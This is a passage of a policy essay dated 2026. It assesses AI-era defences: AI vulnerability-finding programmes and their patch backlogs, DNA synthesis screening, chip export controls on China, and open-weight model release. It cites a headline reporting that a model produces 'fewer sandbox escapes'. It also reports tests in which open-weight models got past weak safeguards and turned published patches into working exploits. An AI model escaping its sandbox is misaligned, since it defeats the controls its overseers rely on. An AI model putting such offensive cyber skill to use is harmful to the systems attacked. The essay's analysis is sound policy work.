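About one reported flaw in eight had a patch. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower count of 217 fixes in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), but he counts entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, and the dashboard's total is broader. He also reads a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. That looks like a misreading, because Anthropic's *About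 this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. His main complaint still holds after both corrections, because flaws are being found much faster than they are being fixed.

Speed is only part of the problem. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. But that average can only include patched flaws, and at the time maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones reported to them. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

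Organisations that fix their own code do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using an ordinary Claude model patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, and Anthropic, which surveyed only some of them, thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The Glasswing figures count flaws found, though, and finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed.

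To address the shortage of reviewers, Anthropic has a scanner that sends reports straight to maintainers who opt in, with no human check. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that maintainers used to get mostly "slop" from AI and now get high-quality reports. But Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that of the 34 reports analysed by Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. The outside firms, by contrast, confirmed 94% of what they reviewed. Without a human check, the maintainers have to sort the reports themselves, and they have the least time to do it.

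### Do defenders get there first?

The theory behind these programmes is older than Mythos. Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, a report for IAPS, called it "differential access", which means shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. They propose three approaches:

- **Promote Access**, for lower-risk capabilities, spreads them as widely as possible.
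- **Manage Access**, for medium-risk ones, controls distribution and puts certain defenders first.
- **Deny by Default**, for the most dangerous, keeps nearly everyone out.

Defenders have priority even under the strictest approach, because they need to prepare for the day when adversaries have something similar.

All of this assumes that defenders can act on what they learn before attackers get a comparable model. Suppose a model finds a flaw. Reviewers take a month to confirm it, the maintainer takes two weeks to patch it, and users take three months to install the patch, for a total of four and a half months. If attackers get a comparable model seven months after the flaw is found, the defenders finish in time. If attackers get one after four months, they have two weeks to break into systems that are still unpatched. If the report also waits three months before review starts, the total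 rises to seven and a half months, and the defenders finish too late in both cases.

The three-month estimate for the last step is a plausible guess. Poireault's magazine, Infosecurity, reported in October that Moody's had found exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so users who install it late are in some ways worse off than before its release.

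Maintainers also face a long queue. If they produced all 629 patches in the seven months after Glasswing began, they managed about 90 a month, and the remaining 4,458 reports would take them roughly four years. That overstates the wait, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check and many must be false alarms. If the false share among these is the same as Stenberg's 19 out of 34, the wait is still about two and a half years. Maintainers will presumably fix the worst flaws first, so the danger should shrink faster than the queue.

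The British estimate suggests that a free equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. This is a rough guide, because the estimate compares models on release and Mythos Preview was never on general sale. Still, it suggests that the head start was a matter of months, while the open-source backlog is measured in years.

So far, attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was oversold. It might equally mean that early repair worked, since maintainers usually get time to fix a flaw before its details are published, or that attackers have easier ways in.

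The assumption holds for a company like Mozilla, which can fix its own code and send the update to its users, but not for a volunteer project with a hundred reports waiting or a hospital that hasn't updated its scheduling software in a year. A better tool for finding flaws would help neither much, because they need people and the money to pay them. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million for open-source security (TNW, 2026). That is nearly $8,000 for each outstanding report, but it comes as credits for using Claude, which can't be used to pay maintainers.

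### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also check that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the material. Staff look into anything the software flags, and if they still have doubts, they can refuse the order and report it.

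On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new DNA screening policy for anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also run its own tests on suppliers, whereas the previous framework relied on their word. A whole institution can lose its funding over a single researcher's violation. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

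The federal policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a future president could revise it. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market, which makes sense because firms that screen carefully now compete with firms that avoid the expense.

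Europe has moved more slowly. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may do more than diplomacy to spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories.

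How many suppliers take part is harder to establish than what the rules require. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Presumably fewer do so today. It also wants enough secrecy that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers are lax, which is a good reason to publish totals without naming suppliers.

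Screening avoids the repair problem. Once a supplier installs good software, it protects people from the next order onwards, and nobody has to persuade a million users to update anything. Screening does need upkeep, because AI tools for biology challenge existing methods. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has developed a proof of concept for watermarking AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function, which could give suppliers more confidence in the orders they fill.

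### Four reasons to want the same defences

A pause would stop new training but leave existing models in circulation, including open-weight ones that nobody can recall. Its supporters therefore need defences in software and biology that hold against roughly today's AI, for decades if necessary. Every new model now adds to the backlog of software flaws to fix, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better still at finding them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). A pause would help because maintainers could work through that backlog. But its supporters can't accept the argument that a company must keep building stronger models so that defenders can have them early.

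These measures are central to defensive acceleration, but Buterin's followers have mixed feelings about the form they take, because the programme gives a powerful tool to whomever one company approves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in the security business. People who want power dispersed would rather see the money go to repairs, clean air and software designs that rule out whole classes of attack, since everyone benefits from those without having to apply.

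A company in the lead has a few months before others match its model, and giving defenders early access is one of the more useful ways to use that time. The company also has a selfish motive to do so, because a disaster caused by a rival's copycat model could lead to regulation of the whole industry. But early access, like access for outside testers, creates more places from which somebody could steal a key or distil the model.

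Under coexistence, rival powers share an interest in keeping terrorists away from pathogens, and a pandemic that began in one country would soon reach the others. DNA screening therefore suits this vision almost entirely. Software defence fits less easily. A patch to the Linux operating system protects servers in Shanghai as well as in Seattle. But if American firms privately harden their own systems while American teams use the same model to practise attacks, China sees its rival's defences and offensive skills both improving, which strains a balance like MAIM. Publishing repairs for shared software and inviting other countries' maintainers into the programme would spread the protection, but wouldn't make the attack practice any less worrying.

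DNA screening is the more robust of the two measures. Early access also helps under all four visions, but how much it helps depends on who gets it and whether they can fix what they find.

### Doubts about access and release

The access lists favour large technology firms. Twelve were among Glasswing's launch partners, while federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appeared less involved, according to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. There is a decent argument for starting with these firms, since billions of people use their products. Individual researchers and volunteer maintainers can also apply for the Defense tier, but a rural water company may have no security staff to fill in the application. Writers in Lawfare who helped to coin the term "differential access" complain that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for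 turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most.

One remedy is already partly in place. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude on behalf of customers, who see only the finished work. A government could pay such firms to protect hospitals and water companies, and cover the cost of fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. It could also fund access for poorer countries, but the American government helps review applications for the top tier, so states that are not on friendly terms with it are unlikely to get that level of access.

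The skills used for defence can also be used for attack. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges this, and the Red Team results are strong evidence for it. A tester who learns to break into banks with permission can later do so without it. User limits, background checks and records of use reduce this risk, and the Defense tier is enough for most of the work.

A defence programme could also become an excuse to release a model sooner. In May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of Mythos-class models. Eighteen days later it announced Fable 5, a version for general use. This didn't break a promise, because Anthropic had made release depend on better safeguards, and its public models do block most cyber work. But it hadn't made release depend on maintainers patching flaws, which had barely begun. If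 a programme helps hospitals prepare two months faster but the developer releases the model three months earlier, the hospitals end up a month worse off. A developer could avoid this by setting a release condition in advance, such as maintainers having patched 80% of the serious flaws it has reported to them, and letting an outsider check that the condition has been met.

The most serious doubt about these defences is whether they will matter against AI far more capable than today's. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Defenders have one lasting advantage in software, which is that they own the code and can rewrite it. Nobody can rewrite the human immune system that quickly, and convincing voices on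 the telephone will continue to deceive people. Supporters of a pause are right that defence can't be the whole plan for superintelligence, but it is still worth having for the years before then and for the weaker systems that will exist whatever happens at the frontier.

### Signs that defence is gaining or losing

Defenders' progress can be measured by the share of confirmed serious flaws that maintainers patch within 90 days, together with the share of users who have installed the patch 90 days after that. If both rise while models keep improving, defenders are gaining. If the queue of unpatched flaws grows every quarter, they are losing. The number of flaws found, which companies like to announce, is a poor measure because it rises when models improve, when they scan more code and when they report the same bug twice.

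It would also help to rescan Firefox with each stronger model, now that its code has been thoroughly checked and repaired once. If a new model finds only a handful of serious flaws in the old code, there may be few left to find, but if it finds another 271, the earlier repairs improved security less than they seemed to.

Investigators should also record, for every major attack, whether a defender already knew about the flaw it exploited. An attack through an unknown flaw suggests that attackers have better tools than defenders, while an attack through a known flaw that had waited months for repair suggests a shortage of repair capacity, which a government can fix with funding.

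For DNA screening, the 2030 targets can be used to measure progress, provided that NIST or another independent body runs the tests and repeats them as biological AI improves. Falling scores from suppliers that had previously passed would be an early warning that design tools are improving faster than screening. The same report should include legitimate customers' waiting times, because laboratories that find screening slow and expensive will press governments to weaken it.

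## Export controls on chips for China

How long defenders have to make repairs depends partly on how quickly Chinese developers, who make the best downloadable models, catch up with American developers. Since October 2022, the US government has tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting the chips they can buy.

### Four years of rules

The first rules targeted China's supply of advanced AI chips, its supercomputers and its chip factories, as Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) explains. They defined an advanced chip partly by how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned chips but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on H800s. A year after the first rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation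 of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole by removing connection speed from the definition.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added more chipmaking tools to its export controls, along with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. The next month its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) capped chip sales to most of the world and restricted exports of the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration rescinded the framework within months.

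It then loosened the rules on Nvidia's H200, an improved H100 that is less advanced than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. BIS used to refuse nearly all applications to sell H200s to China. Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has judged them case by case. The exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. TIME cites an estimate that the rule could still give Chinese companies 890,000 H200s, more than double the number of AI chips that Chinese manufacturers were expected to make in 2026.

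Far fewer chips reached China than the US approved for sale there. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS had approved that many Nvidia and AMD chips by May, but that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

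China's own government was one obstacle to H200 imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's American allowance, which James puts at up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping these chips to China in November, after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter. If they cost $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved, so the shortage of H200s in China is poor evidence that American licensing was strict.

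### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies have also obtained chips without a licence. The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 is uncertain, but later cases suggest the problem is large. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in China at $10 billion, or about 330,000 chips if each cost $30,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that the company had broken no trade laws.

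Much of the suspicion about chip smuggling concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. It made deals with Nvidia worth a reported $12 billion, and some of the chips may have ended up in China (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Researchers have also found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models (Outlook India, *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Those traces don't prove smuggling, because a developer could have rented the chips abroad.

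Renting chips abroad was probably the biggest gap in the controls. A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could still use one in Malaysia over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays an estimate that Chinese companies' remote access was equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

BIS moved against renting on 16 November. By early December its main rules were these:

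- American companies may not sell the most advanced chips to China.
- They may sell H200-class chips there if BIS approves the individual sale.
- A company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it operates. BIS confirmed this in May, and officials dispute whether subsidiaries had been able to buy without one for the previous 18 months, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
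- Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and other embargoed countries must identify the end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).
- Sellers need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion.

The last two come from the November rule, which took effect on the 19th, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule gives companies with pending sales 90 days to get the new licences. Congress may soon put further limits into law through the annual defence bill.

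### From fewer chips to slower progress

A shortage of chips slows training most directly. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how much computing power Huawei has at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, then calculated which Huawei chips would probably fill them. They estimated that the chips now running there equal about 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% (3% to 12%) of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

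Training a model with 10^27 operations would take almost a year at Horinger and less than four weeks at Colossus 2, if each H100 equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A Chinese developer could link more sites or use more chips, but RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calculates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. The Huawei cluster would use more electricity and be harder to run.

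Chips also limit how many ideas researchers can try. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speed-up is close to the square root of 3.5, which implies that a lab must roughly quadruple its compute to double its pace. Pace grows more slowly than compute partly because, although many experiments can run side by side, researchers must wait for some results before designing the next test.

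The effect on how many users a country can serve is closer to proportional. A country with nine times the compute can run about nine times as many copies of a similar model. Parrack argues that the gap in serving users can be even larger than the gap in compute. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left for serving users and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. RAND likewise expects chip limits to affect the total amount of AI a country can run more than the quality of its best model.

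### What the controls have achieved

One large site is a poor measure of the total computing power Chinese developers can use. Converting the other estimates into H100s, with each smuggled or licensed chip counted as one, gives a rough comparison.

| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Horinger, running in November 2026 | 81,000 |
| Smuggled into China, 2024 and 2025 | 450,000 |
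| All Huawei 910Cs sold by March 2026 | 690,000 |
| Licensed for China by May 2026, mostly undelivered | 879,000 |
| Rented abroad by Chinese companies in 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 |

If these estimates are about right, Chinese companies rented more computing power abroad in 2026 than all the 910Cs Huawei had ever sold could supply. The companies might have been much further behind if BIS had restricted renting in 2022. The November rule could therefore do more than the well-known bans on individual chips, as long as data centres can tell who their customers really are.

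The controls most clearly affect Chinese chip manufacturing. Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and Somala and Bye (2026) argue in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that export controls limit its most important ways of catching up. Memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but still produce only about 11% as much computing power.

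Huawei's chips are nevertheless good enough for a growing share of the work. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering users' questions is easier to move to new hardware than training, which needs thousands of chips to work closely together for months. Epoch AI had earlier found, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, that the software for Chinese chips was bug-prone and poorly documented, and it expected developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. DeepSeek's announcement is consistent with that, but every company that adapts its software to Huawei's chips reduces the damage the next American ban would do.

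The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* estimates that American models lead by six to nine months and that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Fist and colleagues similarly estimated a lead of eight months. Six to nine months is a reasonable overall estimate, though the gap is smaller in some fields, such as cyber skills, according to the British figure.

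It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes it to a shortage of capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, or $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese companies would therefore probably have less compute than American ones even if they could buy chips freely. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the chip bans were. The two explanations overlap, because investors have little reason to pay for a data centre that its owner can't fill with good chips.

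The gap between American and Chinese models is even weaker evidence. In cyber skills, it shrank between 2025 and 2026, while the controls were in force. One plausible reason, from the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, is that methods leak as companies study each other's models and hire each other's researchers. Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind (Ahmed 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). But American companies are making their models harder to distil just as BIS restricts chip renting, so a wider gap in 2027 wouldn't show which of the two had worked.

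The controls have thus probably limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best model is. Large chip exports could still undo much of this. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in one year would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

### Has a longer lead bought time for safety?

Export controls directly serve the vision that depends on keeping a lead over China. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the November rule as a way to protect the American lead. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, says in *2028 AI leadership* that tighter controls would help bring about a future in which democracies have a commanding lead, rather than one in which China is close to the frontier.

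Sullivan and Feldman think controls matter more when catching up is hard. When it is easy, the value of controls depends on why. They would be almost useless if China had built a good supply of its own chips, but would still delay it somewhat if it relied on copying American models. At the end of 2026, a Chinese company can catch up with a new model in months, but Huawei will need years to catch up with Nvidia. The controls help a good deal if the leader needs to run more AI than its rival, but much less if it needs to be the only one with a dangerous ability.

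Supporters also argue that a longer lead gives careful developers time to work on safety. So far, leading developers have used very little of their lead that way. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, but those were mostly responses to problems that had already appeared. The clearest voluntary example is Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model until January, though a delay of weeks uses only a small part of a lead of six to nine months.

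Competition at home helps explain this. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google as well as DeepSeek, and keeping chips out of China doesn't put it further ahead of other American companies. Even if the United States led China by two years, one company would find it hard to use that time for safety if its nearest competitor were two months behind. To use it that way, the American companies would have to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

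On Parrack's figures, an American lab with 3.5 times its Chinese counterpart's compute could match that rival's research with about 29% of its own compute, leaving 71% for safety, security and serving customers. If it wanted to keep pulling ahead, it could use twice the rival's compute for research and still have 43% left. These figures assume that the two labs are equally capable and use their chips equally well. Outsiders can't easily check how any company divides its compute, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned check on this.

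The controls also give the government a reason to ask American companies for something in return. Sullivan and Feldman describe the controls as part of an implicit subsidy, because they hold back these companies' strongest competitors. In return, officials could require the companies that benefit most to show an outside auditor how much of their compute goes to safety. Without some such condition, people who support the controls for the sake of safety are relying on executives to use their companies' lead for safety, despite pressure from competitors and investors to use it for growth.

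### Leverage for a pause, and its price

For supporters of a pause, the controls give American negotiators something to offer China, which wants better chips. The United States could supply some in return for verified limits on training. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that a slower America would also have to work seriously to secure Chinese restraint, and access to chips is one of the few things that might persuade China to agree. A chip shortage also leaves inspectors with fewer large sites to watch. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

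But export controls are useful as leverage only if someone can lift them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as split between deal-making with China and strict enforcement. If the president trades chips for ordinary commercial concessions, the United States will have less to offer for a treaty on AI. If Congress writes the bans into law, negotiators may have nothing to offer. A bill could avoid both problems by letting the president lift specified controls only in return for inspections and a cap on training.

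The controls also make a later treaty harder to verify. By March 2026, Huawei had sold about 1.5 million units of its two main AI chips, none of which appear in American records. CNAS (2025) warns that China's investments could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control. Each year of controls gives Chinese companies more reason to build such a supply chain and the Chinese government more reason to suspect that an American proposal for a pause is another attempt to hold China back.

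Letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad could be a useful compromise. A chip in a Malaysian data centre is easier to monitor than one in China, and the data centre's operator can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Someone who hopes for a treaty might therefore prefer supervised renting, with a cap on each customer's training compute, to a ban that sends those customers to Huawei. Supporters of an American lead would object that even supervised customers get experience and revenue from American hardware.

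### Coexistence and defence

The controls undermine multipolar coexistence the most, because they aim to widen the American lead. MAIM can work with a modest lead, but it is harder to sustain at a ratio of nine to one if AI does more and more of the research, because extra chips then also act as extra researchers. Chinese leaders would then have more reason to strike early.

Controls on other buyers fit coexistence much better. The November rule covers more than 20 embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea. China may have its own reasons to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and unstable neighbours. The two powers could agree on a shared list of buyers to refuse, while the United States relaxed some limits on China itself. This would keep the controls that support nonproliferation.

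Whether export controls help defensive acceleration depends on what defenders can do with the extra time. If repairs take four and a half months and a comparable Chinese model is free to download after four, controls that stretched the gap to six months would let defenders everywhere, including in China, finish in time. The same delay would also keep a useful free model from people who can't afford a closed one, some of them defenders.

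Buterin's followers also have reason to dislike a system in which officials in Washington decide who can get computing power. Chips are general-purpose, so a rule that stops someone training a dangerous model can also stop someone scanning hospital software or designing a vaccine. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American chips abroad also help to spread Chinese models. Supporters of an American lead see that as a problem, but it may give a small company in Jakarta its cheapest access to a capable model.

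Regulators can't tell whether a chip will be used for defence or attack, but they can count how many a customer orders. A few hundred chips are enough for much security or medical work, while frontier training takes tens of thousands. A quick licence for small orders in Brazil or Indonesia would keep chips available to many legitimate users at little risk, provided BIS capped each customer's total so that smugglers couldn't split a large order into small ones.

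## Releasing model weights openly

Chip controls limit who can train a frontier model, but running one takes far fewer chips. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that once a developer has posted the weights, export controls work only if they target the right chokepoints. Governments therefore also have to decide which weights developers may post.

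### What release allows, and why nobody can undo it

Anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own computers, so a hospital can process patient records without sending them to a technology company. Users can adapt their copy to a new task or language, and the developer can't later change it or switch it off. Some safety research also requires the weights, because a chat window doesn't show a model's internal workings.

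Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of projects that no company was likely to sell. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. Mozilla also found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires, so outsiders can test how these models behave but can't fully check the data they were trained on.

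Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer permanently loses the power to monitor how people use that copy, keep its safeguards in place or withdraw it, just as if the copy had been stolen. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to recall a model, but if the model's weights are open, the order could only stop further official downloads.

A developer can correct a mistaken decision to wait by releasing the weights later, but it can't take back weights it has already released. This favours waiting when the danger is unclear.

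### The gap in late 2026

In early December 2026, the leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured its lag by finding the first public closed model to reach the same score on a general index. That model, Claude Fable 5.1, came out 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

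Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months in general ability for early 2026, and six to seven months for the cyber skills of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to questions they can see.

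### Three governments, no ban

In July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of technology companies signed Microsoft's open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Washington decided against a ban, but in October the Department of Homeland Security excluded DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian purchasing. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, point out that nobody yet knows whether the order covers American models trained with DeepSeek's help.

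In a July speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for more open source as well as security and control. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both but hasn't decided how to balance them. State media stress open source. Guangming Online, in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), presents open models as a way to close a global "intelligence gap" and reports that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from Hugging Face.

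In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology that is already public would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Brand and Lambert expect automatic approval for open-source releases, so the proposal would change little at first. But it would create an approval step to which the Chinese government could later add conditions.

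The EU's AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some documentation requirements, unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, a threshold that DeepSeek R1's base model would not have reached.

### Evidence of added risk

The best evidence concerns cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with no security training and others for an expert with ten years' experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier.

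In the second test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Nobody was defending the network, so the test measures a model's skill better than its chances against a well-defended network. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the testers.

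Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April. In tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A difference of six could easily be chance. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Z.ai posted GLM-5.3's weights in late August, less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI's broader measure suggests a larger gap, but defenders still had little time to prepare.

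Epoch AI also had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A closed model might do the same, but its developer could block the request and identify the customer.

These experiments tested what the models can do in a laboratory, so they don't show that open release has increased the number of real attacks. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

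The biological risk is mostly an inference about stronger models. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. That finding doesn't show whether the answers would help anyone build a weapon. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences would take years. If he is right, releasing even one such model could be disastrous.

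### Evidence of added benefit

Researchers have mostly measured the benefits of open weights by counting users. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects in the index that disclose their approach, 23 build at least partly on open weights. Neither count measures how many projects would have succeeded with a closed model.

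On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that, at list prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A security team with $1,000 could run 80 tasks on the first model or about 3,570 on the second. But attackers pay the same lower price, and some of the difference comes from DeepSeek's efficient engineering, which a closed model could also have.

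### What each vision gains or loses

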